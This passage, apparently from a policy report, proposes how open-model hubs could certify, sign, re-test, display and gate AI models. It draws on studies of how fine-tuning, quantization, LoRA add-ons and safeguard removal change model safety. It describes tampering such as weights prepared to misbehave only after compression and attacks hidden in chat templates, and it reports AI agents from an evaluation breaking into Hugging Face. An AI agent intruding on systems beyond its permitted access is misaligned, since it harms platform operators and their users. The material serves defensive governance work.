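Edelman suggested other remedies for website seals, including government licensing, publication of users' complaints and liability for negligent certifiers. A hub could publish complaints about a certified model beside its certificate without needing a new law.

### When the hub's owner also publishes models

All these safeguards depend on whoever runs them, and Hugging Face will soon belong to a company with its own models. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the platform, and Tech.eu reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models to the hub, with more than 500, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. If Hugging Face picked its certifiers after the sale, Nvidia would be choosing who judges its own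 models and its competitors'.

A platform with its own models could favour them without pressuring a certifier, by recognising certifiers whose tests happen to suit those models. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 describes a similar conflict from the 1980s, when American Airlines ran a flight-booking system that other airlines also used. The system listed American's flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president openly defended this as the competitive reason for building the system.

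Nvidia's interests are more mixed than American's were. Fortune (2026) points out that people who download open models usually run them on Nvidia's processors, so the company can profit from a competitor's model too. That weakens its motive to treat competitors unfairly, but it also gives Nvidia a reason to prefer lenient certifiers for everyone, since keeping popular models off the hub could reduce demand for its hardware.

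Nvidia may also acquire stakes in other developers on the hub. *It's official* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Nvidia may invest $2.5 billion in Thinking Machines, which develops Inkling. A certifier or hub that disclosed only conflicts over Nvidia's own models would omit any conflict created by this investment.

Nvidia and Hugging Face both promise neutrality. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the aim was to keep running an "independently neutral platform" within Nvidia, DW reports. But a year earlier, Hugging Face had reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia because its founders wanted to stay independent. The US Justice Department is now asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Because the inquiry is about competition,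 it may not deal with certifiers.

The same conflict exists at Kaggle, which Google owns, and ModelScope, which Alibaba set up, because both companies publish open models. A hub whose owner publishes models should let an outside body decide which certifiers qualify and assign them by lot, at least for the owner's models and those of its direct competitors. The hub could pay into the central fund but should have no say in how the fund pays each certifier. If the hub refused to recognise a qualified certifier, it should have to publish its reasons.

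## Tying a certificate to exact files, copies and modified versions

A certifier can vouch only for the files it tested. Anyone who later downloads Heron-8B, the imaginary chat model, needs to check that the certificate belongs to the files they received. Digital signatures solve this problem for ordinary software, and they also work for AI models. But a signature matches only the exact files that were signed, and many people run compressed or retrained copies whose files are different.

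### How a certifier signs a model

1. The certifier computes a digest of every file it tested. The usual method, SHA-256, gives a code of 64 characters for a file of any size.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest.
3. It signs a statement that contains the manifest and the test results. Signing requires a private key, which only the certifier has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
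4. It enters the signature in a public log that anyone can read and nobody can quietly edit.
5. After a download, the user's software computes the digests again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the log entry.

The Open Source Security Foundation already has a standard format for most of this, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). One signature covers the whole manifest and sits in a separate file, so the signer doesn't have to alter or repackage the model (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). A free program signs or checks a model with a single command.

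The manifest should include the small files as well as the weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites attacks that leave the weights untouched and hide in a model's chat template, the text that arranges a conversation before the model reads it.

An OMS signature by itself shows only who signed the files and whether anyone has changed them since. The format has a section for extra information, such as compliance details, but it was not yet supported in 2025. A certifier could instead save the certificate alongside the model's files and add its digest to the manifest, so that one signature covers both.

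For Heron-8B, the record might look like this, with invented details and shortened digests:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Digest method | SHA-256 |
| Weights, first file (8 GB) | 7c1e…90b4 |
| Weights, second file (8 GB) | e25a…1f6d |
| Model settings | 03d8…c7a2 |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | b91f…5e30 |
| Chat template | 4a66…d81c |
| Text of the certificate | d07b…22e9 |
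| Signer | The certifier, with a key that it keeps on its own systems |
| Date signed | 1 December 2026 |
| Certificate expires | 1 June 2027 |
| Public log entry | No. 48,211,907 |
| List of revoked certificates | On the certifier's website, updated daily |

The record names the digest method so that certifiers can switch to another if someone finds a weakness in it.

At 1 gigabyte a second, a computer would need 16 seconds to check Heron-8B's weights and about 17 minutes to check a 1-terabyte model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes using graphics processors for the largest models, because ordinary processors are too slow to repeat the check at every stage.

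### Why a certificate should list digests

A repository's owner can change its files at any time. If Heron-8B's certificate named only the repository, the company could upload new weights the next day and keep the badge. It might do so for a good reason, such as fixing a bug, but nobody would have tested the new files.

Digests also let a certificate apply to copies of the files obtained elsewhere. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a file has the same signature whichever registry distributes it, so the signature can't show where a copy came from. This is a drawback for a company that wants to control its suppliers, but it is useful for a safety certificate because someone who gets Heron-8B from a mirror or a colleague's memory stick can check it in the same way.

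### Which hubs sign models now

The clearest example is NGC, Nvidia's catalogue of AI models and software. Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes there since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. These models have a "Signed" badge, and users can download the signature and use it to check the files. A successful check shows that the files came from Nvidia and are unaltered. It doesn't show how the model behaves, and Nvidia signs as the publisher, not as an independent certifier.

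Google has tried a more automatic approach on Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Kaggle then checks the signature and displays its status. Uploaders don't have to do anything extra, which makes this attractive for a hub with many amateur users. It is unclear how many models on Kaggle now have signatures.

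Hugging Face does not appear to check OMS signatures. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* lists Hugging Face among the hubs that could integrate the signing software. Sigstore is a free public service that issues temporary signing credentials and logs signatures.

A signature helps only if someone checks it. In July 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* reported that checking models on download was still a manual step, even though Nvidia signs its catalogue. The software company Red Hat ships a tool that checks signatures before a company's servers start a model. Programs for running models at home, such as Ollama, would need the same feature before certificates could protect their users.

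### Expiry and revocation after a download

The expiry date is part of the signed certificate, so a program can compare it with the computer's clock without going online. The program can warn the user if the certificate has expired, but the model will still run.

The program has to check this date separately, because a signature can still be valid after the certificate has expired. Sigstore's signing credentials last only long enough to sign one model, but according to Sigstore, people can still check the signature after the credential expires. A program that checked only the signature would accept Heron-8B's certificate forever.

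Revocation is harder because the user's computer needs new information. Suppose that in February 2027 a researcher finds a prompt that makes Heron-8B help with any fraud, and the certifier revokes the certificate. The certifier can't delete the old log entry, but it can add a signed notice that cancels it. A program with an internet connection could find the notice the next time it loads the model. A computer that stays offline would show the certificate as valid until June.

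An attacker could also block the revocation notice. The certifier should therefore publish a signed and dated list of revoked certificates every day, even when nothing has changed. A program whose copy of the list is more than a week old should show "status unknown" instead of "certified".

### Keeping the certifier's key away from the hub

In the Kaggle prototype, the hub confirms who is signing. A certifier shouldn't rely on the hub for this, because an intruder who controlled it could replace a model's files, sign the new ones in someone else's name and put a badge next to them. Hubs have to plan for intruders, since AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 (Techdirt lists reports on the incident).

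If the certifier keeps its private key on its own systems, an intruder on the hub can hide a certificate or put it on the wrong page, but cannot make a valid one for new files. The user's software also needs to get the public key from somewhere other than the hub. NVIDIA instructs users to fetch the model, the signature and the public key from its own service. An intruder who controlled the whole service could replace all three, and only users who had saved the old key would notice.

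A separate key also means that users don't have to trust the hub's owner, which matters if the owner publishes competing models. The certifier can spot signatures it did not authorise by watching the public log, such as those made by an employee misusing the key.

### How further training changes safety

A modified version of a model has new digests, so the original's certificate does not match it. The original's test results may still apply, but the evidence suggests that nobody can tell without testing the modified version.

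*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public derivatives on Hugging Face with the instruction-following models they were based on. It used 15 public tests and scored each model from 0 to 100, separately for safety and for accepting harmless requests. The table shows how much the scores of six of the derivatives differ from those of their originals.

| Derivative | Change in safety score | Change in score for accepting harmless requests |
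|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, code-instruct | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, "Abliterated" | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, FC | +18.5 | −29.7 |

The last model's measured safety improved greatly, but largely because it became less helpful to people with harmless questions. The "Abliterated" model barely changed, although its name suggests that its maker had removed its refusals. Model cards were no better a guide than names, since derivatives whose cards included a note about safety ranged from almost unchanged to much less safe.

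The figures show that a certifier can't predict a derivative's result from its name or purpose. They may not be typical of the hub, because the models were small and the researchers favoured well-documented ones.

Training on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites an experiment in which training a Llama 2 chat model on school mathematics problems had this effect. Other researchers found that training examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage.

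### How compression changes safety

People who run a model on a laptop usually have a compressed copy. A 4-bit copy, for example, rounds each weight to one of sixteen values. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three small chat models and their 4-bit copies the same requests.

Compression affected the three models differently. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts before compression and 34.8% afterwards, but the compressed copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. Qwen2.5-3B became easier to push into harmful answers. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the share of answers an AI judge rated harmful rose from 18.0% to 24.2% after compression. By Kaya's own ratings, the rise was 19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 33. Qwen3-4B did not change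 significantly.

The number of bits alone doesn't determine whether compression will change a model's results. The popular Q4_K_M format did not change the results for Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B, but another format with the same number of bits did change them for Qwen2.5-3B. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports that one of six Q4_K_M copies failed the safety review, and warns against approving a compressed copy just because its answers are still good.

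Averages can hide these changes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused on average 18.6% of harmless requests before compression and 19.1% after compression to 4 bits. Yet the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in one model and fell by 15.2 in another. Neither this study nor Kaya's found a significant change in refusals at 8 bits, which gives some reason to treat 8-bit copies more leniently. But Kaya's models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently to compression.

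### Copies of models without safeguards

Compressed copies can also keep a model available after the hub removes the original. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Among repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026, it found 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 per original.

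Three accounts made 52% of the copies. Only 24% of the 1,055 producers who removed safeguards also made compressed copies. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, and those copies would stay online even if Hugging Face closed the producer's account. Some copies are also on other hubs, such as Ollama.

These counts are approximate because an AI model sorted the repositories, and 10a Labs did not have people check its decisions or estimate its error rate. Still, a Hugging Face rule requiring accounts that convert models in bulk to record the digest of each file they start from would have covered about half of these copies, even if it had applied to only three accounts. It would also make those accounts' ordinary conversions easier to certify.

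Hugging Face's content policy doesn't make clear whether models with their safeguards removed are allowed. It bans models designed for cyberattacks, but as Stokel-Walker points out, removing safeguards doesn't prove that the maker had this purpose. The GLM-5.3 version that Hugging Face took down in October had "offensive cyber" in its name. Another version from the same account, also without safeguards, stayed online, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A version from a different account also stayed online. Its makers described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one of the three versions.

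Developers who remove a model's safeguards say this doesn't make it a weapon. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a program that removes safeguards, calls safety training "censorship" and says his program "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make such programs possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

There is some evidence for both views. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, while the other 75% could have had legitimate or harmful uses. A model's name is therefore a poor basis for a decision. Test results would at least give the hub's staff the same kind of evidence about every version.

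### Add-ons that leave the original files unchanged

Many derivatives are not complete models. In a common method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on that adjusts them when the model runs. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. An add-on can describe a change to the whole table as the product of two smaller tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many as the original.

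Such a small file can change what people use a model for. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which they treated as deepfake generators. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. Of these models, 80% were LoRA add-ons, which a user could make with as few as 20 pictures of a person and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. At least one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

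Hawkins and colleagues also examined derivatives of two popular image model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They identified 2,083 as deepfake models, and 96% of these targeted women. Hugging Face hosted 197 of them, although its policy bans content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented". The researchers judged the models by their names and descriptions, without generating images, so they could have missed models with neutral descriptions.

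An add-on can change what a model produces while the original files still match their digests. A program could then correctly report that a user's image model has a certificate while an add-on makes it produce pictures of a neighbour. The program should remove the "certified" label when the user loads an add-on, unless the certifier tested that exact combination.

### Finding a copy's original

The five cases below are all copies of Heron-8B. The hub has to know that a model is a copy before it can decide what to do with the certificate. Uploaders often, but not always, name the original on the model's page. 10a Labs could not identify the original for 6.3% of the repositories in its study.

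The hub can look for undeclared copies by comparing weights. For each certified model, it could store 10,000 weights from fixed positions. When someone uploads a model with the same number and size of layers, the hub would read the weights at those positions and calculate their correlation with the stored ones. An exact copy would score 1, and a compressed or lightly retrained copy should come close. A model trained from scratch should score about 0.

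This comparison takes little enough compute to run on every upload, but a determined uploader could defeat it by heavily retraining the model, which weakens the match, or by rearranging its weights in a way that doesn't change its answers. A match is good evidence that a model is a copy, but a model without a match may still be one.

### Case 1: an identical re-upload

If another account uploads Heron-8B's files under a new name, the certificate should carry over in full, with the same expiry date, and any revocation should apply to both repositories. The hub can detect the copy under any name by looking up its file digests.

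The hub should also check for extra files. Even if all the certified files match, the new repository could contain a script that installs malware when the model loads. The hub should show the certificate only when the manifest lists every file that affects the model.

### Case 2: a format conversion

A pure conversion stores the same weights in a different layout. Every digest changes, but there is no reason to repeat the safety tests if someone can prove that the conversion was faithful. The simplest way to prove this is to repeat the conversion and check that the resulting files match. Liu and Tsai took a small Qwen model from its developer's repository, converted it with the program named by the publisher of a converted copy, and got exactly the same file.

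The test covered only one repository. A newer version of the conversion program produced the same weights but different metadata, so a checker should compare the weights separately from the metadata. If the weights match, the certifier can sign a short statement linking the new digests to the original certificate. The certifier should also compare the chat template and run a few ordinary questions, because a conversion can preserve the weights and still not work properly. The hub can find undeclared conversions by reading the weights out of both formats, which should give an exact match.

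### Case 3: a compressed copy

Here the certificate should carry over only after a re-test, though a shorter one is enough. The certifier has to confirm that the copy came from Heron-8B and still behaves acceptably.

Repeating the compression would answer the first question, but publishers rarely give enough detail to do it. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the usual format for running models on home computers. None recorded everything needed to rebuild its file exactly, but the missing details were often minor. For four Qwen repositories, the researchers reproduced seven of eight files exactly after adding a build setting and a list of how the publisher had compressed each part of the model. Publishers also need to share the calibration file that guided the compression, since the researchers' attempt to recreate one gave different results.

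An exact rebuild is valuable because tampering can be very hard to detect. Liu and Tsai made tiny changes to the weights for a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The changes were too small for any of their three statistical checks to detect, but they would have changed the digest.

A faithful copy can still behave differently from the original, so the certifier also has to re-test it. The certifier could send the copy the same 1,300 requests about fraud, malware and harmless subjects that it sent the original. Suppose the copy refuses 440 of the 500 fraud requests instead of 460, because 35 refusals became answers and 15 answers became refusals. The net change of 20 is nearly three times its standard error, √(35 + 15) ≈ 7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The copy's refusal rate of 88% is also below the 90% pass mark.

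The certifier should compare totals like these rather than single answers, because Kaya found that even 8-bit copies changed the judged result for 3% to 10% of requests without significantly changing the overall rate. It should also test more than refusals, since *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that compression affected refusals, deception and instruction-following independently.

The re-test might also catch a more deliberate trick. Kaya cites research in which a model behaved well at full precision and badly after compression because someone had prepared its weights to do so. Repeating the compression would reproduce the bad copy.

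For compressed versions, the certifier could skip the most expensive tests, such as the attacks on simulated company networks, because compression is unlikely to give a model new abilities. It could also test the common compressed versions together with the original before release. The publisher of one small Qwen model offered 23 compressed versions. Running 1,300 requests on each would produce about 30,000 answers, which is practical for an automated test.

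### Case 4: a small add-on trained on medical text

If a clinic trains an add-on for Heron-8B on doctor-patient conversations, the certificate's claim about behaviour should lapse until someone tests the model and add-on together, even if the clinic did not intend to weaken the model.

*SafeTune* (2026) describes a very similar case. After training on 8,000 consultations, Llama-3.2-3B refused 57.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test, down from 87.0%, and began to explain how to make illegal substances. Its score on a medical exam hardly changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a clinic that checked only that score would have missed the problem.

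Other studies mostly agree. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), however, found that medical training made one family of models safer and several others less safe.

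The re-test should therefore repeat the certificate's refusal tests and add questions about medical safety. The result for attacks on company networks would probably still hold, since medical conversations teach little about hacking, but a claim about biological weapons would need new tests.

If the add-on fails, the clinic may be able to repair it. One method in *SafeTune* raised refusals from 57.5% to 72.0% in about three seconds of computing. In a separate run, a stronger version of the method cut refusals to 13.5% and ruined the model's medical knowledge, so the certifier would have to test again after any repair.

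A separate add-on file doesn't contain Heron-8B's weights, so the hub can't compare them directly. But the add-on's settings usually name the original model, and the sizes of its tables narrow down which model it could modify. If the clinic has merged the add-on into a full model, the hub can subtract Heron-8B's weights from the new ones. If the difference can be written as the product of two thin tables, that is a strong sign of a merged add-on.

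### Case 5: a version with the safeguards removed

The claim about behaviour should lapse immediately, and a shorter re-test would only confirm the problem. The uploader could still apply for a new certificate with narrower claims, for example that the files contain no malware.

The certifier ran Heron-8B's network attack test without the safeguards, so the result remains useful for the copy unless someone has also trained it to hack. The hub's staff could take the result into account but shouldn't display it as a certificate for files that nobody has tested.

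To find undeclared versions, the hub could compare weights and then send 100 fraud requests to any close match. The original would refuse about 92. A copy that refused about 3, like the certifier's own stripped version, would be easy to identify whatever its name. This test is also fairer to uploaders than searching for words like "uncensored", because the "Abliterated" model in Han and Takahashi's study was almost as safe as its original.

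Some uploaders will still manage to hide where a model came from. If the hub only displays certificates, they gain little, because a model the hub can't trace has no certificate to show. They gain more if the hub restricts known copies without safeguards, since a disguised copy would escape the restriction.

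## Displaying, ranking, gating or blocking

Once a hub has confirmed that a certificate is genuine and matches a model's files, it has to decide what difference the certificate makes. The table lists its six main options from mildest to strictest. Many downloads come from automated scripts, whose users may never open the model's page, so the table shows what a script's user would see when downloading an uncertified copy of Heron-8B. The messages are invented.

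| Option | What the script's user sees |
|---|---|
| Show certificates | Nothing. The download works as before. |
| Show that a certificate is missing | Nothing, unless the script asks for the model's status. The answer is then "not tested". |
| Filter and rank by certificate | Nothing if the script names the model. A script that takes the top search result may get a different model. |
| Warn in the download tool | "Warning: these files have no valid certificate." The download continues. |
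| Gate uncertified models | "Log in and accept the conditions for this model." The download stops until the user does so. |
| Refuse to list uncertified models | "This model is unavailable because it has no certificate." The download fails. |

### What the hub would have to change

Displaying certificates takes the least work. The upload form needs a place to attach a certificate, and the hub has to check the signature and digests before displaying it. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main site for sharing Python software, found that neither it nor its users could verify many of the signatures developers had uploaded, and it now rejects any it can't verify (PyPI, 2024). The hub's programming interface, which other software uses to communicate with the hub, should return the certificate with the list of files. Appeals would be rare and would mostly concern certificates on the wrong model.

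To show missing certificates, the hub has to give every existing model a status. It should distinguish "not tested", "expired", "failed" and "revoked", both on the model's page and in the API. If a certificate expires because the certifier is late, the developer should be able to have the status changed to "renewal in progress".

Filtering requires the search system to store each claim separately, so that a school in Spain can look for chat models that passed a test in Spanish. Ranking affects everyone who searches, including people who never chose a filter. The hub should publish its ranking rule, let developers challenge their models' positions, and use certificates only to rank models that match a search about equally well.

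Adding a warning to the download tool requires changing Hugging Face's software and other programs that fetch models, such as Ollama. Tools for ordinary software already have similar features. RedMonk's *Modern Software Registries are a Trust Service* (2026) describes a setting that blocks packages published too recently in the tool for npm, the main site for JavaScript packages. Another tool, pnpm, detects when a new release has weaker proof of origin than earlier ones. A tool for models could similarly stop when a new version lacks the certificate that the old one had.

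The tool should warn only when a model has failed a test or lost its certificate. If 30,000 of 3 million models had certificates, a warning for every uncertified model would appear on 99% of repositories, and people would soon ignore it.

With gating, an uncertified model can still be uploaded, but users have to log in and accept conditions to access it until it has a certificate. Scripts then have to provide proof that their user has done this, which can stop automated work altogether. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues, 2024) left out 5,138 gated Hugging Face models because the researchers could not accept the terms of so many. Gating an existing model could also break programs that depend on it, so the hub should give notice and decide appeals before the gate takes effect.

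If a platform refuses to list uncertified models, each upload becomes an application for listing. The platform keeps the files in private storage and out of search results during testing. Developers need a right of appeal to someone who did not make the original decision, because a mistaken refusal keeps the model off the hub completely.

Even displaying certificates, the mildest option, can have some effect if organisations make their own rules about them. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* already tells staff to check a hub's security badges before using a model and to record the exact version.

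### Optional and compulsory signing

Digital signatures give the best evidence on how many developers join an optional scheme, because several software sites support them under different rules. Schorlemmer and colleagues studied four sites from 2015 to 2023: Maven Central (Java packages), PyPI, Docker Hub (software bundled with everything it needs to run) and Hugging Face. They could not assign developers to sites at random, so they ran a "quasi-experiment", comparing signing rates across sites with different rules, and before and after rule changes and major cyberattacks. The study included only projects with at least five versions.

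| Site | Rule on signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures, 2015–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Compulsory since 2005 | 97.1% | 68.5% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Optional, played down from 2018 and dropped in May 2023 | 0.2% | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face | Optional, with no stated policy | 0.1% | 20.2% |

On Hugging Face, developers sign individual changes to a repository rather than the finished model. They signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes in 2023, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. Researchers couldn't find out why the others failed because Hugging Face does not publish its users' public keys.

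Maven Central's signing requirement produced many signatures, but about a quarter of those from 2023 were invalid, mostly because of expired, missing or faulty keys. Docker Hub's signatures were all valid because its tool prevents people from uploading bad ones. A hub that requires certificates should therefore also check them automatically.

Signing rates did not noticeably change after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the largest ever made through a software supplier, or after an attack on Docker Hub itself. A hub probably can't rely on a scandal to persuade developers to seek certificates.

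The gap between 97% and 1% is so large that the compulsory rule probably explains most of it, though the sites differ in other ways too. For example, Hugging Face has more researchers, who may have less reason to sign their work.

These figures are out of date, and optional signing has since done much better on PyPI. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of uploads that year included an attestation, in this case a signed record of where a file came from. The main reason is probably convenience. According to Sigstore, projects that use PyPI's recommended publishing method with the standard GitHub tool now produce attestations automatically, without managing any keys.

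A safety certificate can't be automatic in the same way, because someone has to test the model and the model may fail. The hub could still automate the application, for example by offering to send each new version to a certifier.

High adoption also doesn't prove that the files are safe. RedMonk describes a 2026 attack, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, in which intruders took over the systems that built and published packages. The malicious packages had valid proof of origin because they came from the authorised systems.

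Mandatory behaviour checks can fail too. *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (2023) cites an experiment in which researchers submitted 615 voice apps that broke the stores' rules. Amazon's Alexa store approved all of them, and Google's approved 39%. Some studies blame reviewers for relying on what developers said instead of testing the apps. A hub that required certificates without re-testing some of the models could have the same problem.

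### Whether badges change behaviour

Many developers on npm put badges on their project pages to show, for example, that the software passes its tests. *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) examined 294,941 npm packages, 46% of which had at least one badge. Badges based on an automatic check were more reliable than those that only made a claim. Of the packages with a quality-assurance badge, 93.5% contained test code, compared with about 61% of all packages.

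In a smaller group of 1,762 packages, downloads rose by 33% on average when a package got its first badge. The gain faded over time, though more slowly for quality-assurance badges. Among popular packages, those with more than about five kinds of badge tended to have fewer downloads, which is a reason for a hub to show one clear certificate instead of several symbols.

The study can't show that badges caused the rise. Developers often add a badge when they start using a new testing service or tidy up a project, and those improvements may on their own attract users. Still, *Heard It through the Gitvine* (Lamba, Trockman and colleagues, 2020) found that visibility and competition affected which quality tools npm developers adopted. Displaying certificates might therefore encourage some developers to apply for certification.

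Google Play's badge for apps is closer to a safety certificate because it depends on an outside test. An app that passes can show an "Independent security review" badge, according to Google's *More ways for users to identify independently security tested apps* (2023). Google began promoting the badge with VPN apps, which handle all of a user's internet traffic. It added a banner to VPN searches and created a public directory with details of each assessment. Google says an app that passes may still have vulnerabilities.

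In January 2025 Google introduced a more prominent "Verified" badge for VPNs, which appears in search results and on the app's page. The main conditions are a more demanding outside test, at least 10,000 installs, 250 reviews and 90 days on the store (Zou and Lin, 2025, *Helping users find trusted apps on Google Play*). According to TechRadar's *The end of fake VPNs?*, the developer also needs an organisation account.

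Android Authority's *Google's VPN badging system from 2023 is rolling out* (2025) counted about two dozen qualifying apps among hundreds of VPNs, more than a year after the badge was first announced. This suggests that an optional certificate will leave most models uncertified, even when the hub promotes it in search results. The count does not show whether the badge changed which apps people installed.

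A model hub shouldn't copy the 90-day condition, because most of the interest in a new open model has passed by then.

Layout also affects what users notice. Lin, Birrell and Juneja (2023), in *Data Safety vs. App Privacy*, interviewed 12 Android and 12 iPhone users about the privacy labels in their app stores. Android users generally liked having security information on the label, and iPhone users wanted it too. But most participants missed important details because they had to open a menu to see them. The study was small, but the problem is easy to avoid, so a hub should put a certificate's main exclusions, such as "tested only in English", right next to the badge.

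### What testing would cost

The table compares the cost of several testing plans with Hugging Face's revenue of about $150 million a year (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision*). The $500 price is an assumption for a mostly automated test. The $3,950 price is what Leviathan Security Group charges for a different product, the manual app review that Google Play's "Verified" badge requires (*App Defense Alliance Mobile Profile Certification (previously MASA)*). Leviathan charges up to $6,500 for a faster start.

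| Models tested | Number | Price per test | Total | Compared with revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 3 million | $500 (assumed) | $1.5 billion | 10 times |
| All new models for a year | 912,500 | $500 (assumed) | $456 million | 3 times |
| Most-used 1% | 30,000 | $500 (assumed) | $15 million | 10% |
| Most-used 1% | 30,000 | $3,950 (real, for apps) | $118.5 million | 79% |

Testing every model is not feasible, and testing the most-used 1% is affordable only if most tests are automated. Even then, the $15 million cost is large for a company that Estrada describes as nearing profitability, although it is only about 0.1% of what Nvidia has agreed to pay for the company.

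A mixed plan would spend more per model on the riskiest models. Suppose the hub paid for 30,000 automated tests at $500 each, 300 manual reviews at $5,500 each (Leviathan's standard price) and 20 limited audits at $300,000 each (the lower estimate from Brundage and colleagues). This would cost $22.65 million, about 15% of revenue. The numbers of reviews and audits are assumptions.

Certificates also need renewal. Leviathan's app reviews last a year, but Heron-8B's certificate expires after six months. Repeating the automated tests every six months would add another $15 million a year to the mixed plan. Developers or business users could pay part of this through a central fund.

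### Why most flagged models could be harmless

Suppose 0.1% of 3 million models are harmful, and an automated test correctly classifies 99% of harmful models and 99% of harmless ones. The total number of models is real, but the percentages are hypothetical.

| | Harmful models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 2,970 | 29,970 |
| Test does not flag it | 30 | 2,967,030 |

Of the 32,940 flagged models, only 2,970, or about 9%, are harmful. The test is accurate, but there are so many harmless models that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the harmful ones. If the hub automatically blocked every flagged model, it would block about ten harmless models for each harmful one.

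The share of flags that are correct depends on how common harmful models are. 10a Labs counted 11,635 repositories without safeguards, about 0.4% of 3 million. If all of them qualified as harmful, about 28% of flags would be correct, but the true share would depend on how the hub defined harm.

Reviewing all 32,940 flags by hand would take 37 people a full year, assuming two hours per model and 1,800 working hours per person. Blocking first and waiting for appeals would save work only because some owners would never appeal. Many repositories are abandoned, and a student may not have time to appeal. A low number of appeals would therefore be poor evidence that the test was accurate.

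If the hub tested only the most-used 1% of models, it would get about 330 flags, which a small team could review. But 91% of those flags would still be wrong if harmful models were as rare in this group as on the whole hub.

Flags are much more reliable when the test is run on a group in which harmful models are more common. Suppose the hub picks 1,000 models that closely match a certified original but refuse far fewer requests, and 200 of them are harmful. The same test would correctly flag 198 and wrongly flag 8, so 96% of the flags would be right.

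Another option is to run a second test on every flagged model. If the two tests made unrelated mistakes, about 91% of the models that failed both would be harmful. But the tests may make the same mistakes. For example, two AI graders could both wrongly flag a model that explains computer viruses to students as one that helps criminals, so a person should still review a model before the hub blocks it permanently.

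### Temporary blocks and appeals

A hub sometimes has to act before a full review. RedMonk describes a malicious release of LiteLLM, a popular Python package, that was downloaded more than 119,000 times in the few hours it was online, because automated systems kept installing the newest version.

PyPI has a useful intermediate step called quarantine. According to PyPI, administrators can mark a project as potentially harmful and, without deleting it, make it hard to install. If the suspicion is wrong, they can restore the project.

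A model hub could quarantine a model when it has strong evidence of malware or severe harm, and leave other flagged models available during review. It should tell the uploader which test the model failed, without revealing the exact prompts. If the uploader appeals, a different, randomly chosen certifier should repeat the test at no charge.

PyPI dealt with 66% of malware reports within 4 hours in 2025, and 92% within 24 hours. Appeals about a model's behaviour would probably take longer, because malicious code is easier to recognise than a harmful tendency. Three working days seems a reasonable limit for reviewing quarantined models. If reviewers missed it, the model would return to the hub automatically, unless they suspected malware or illegal material.

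### Which models should need a certificate

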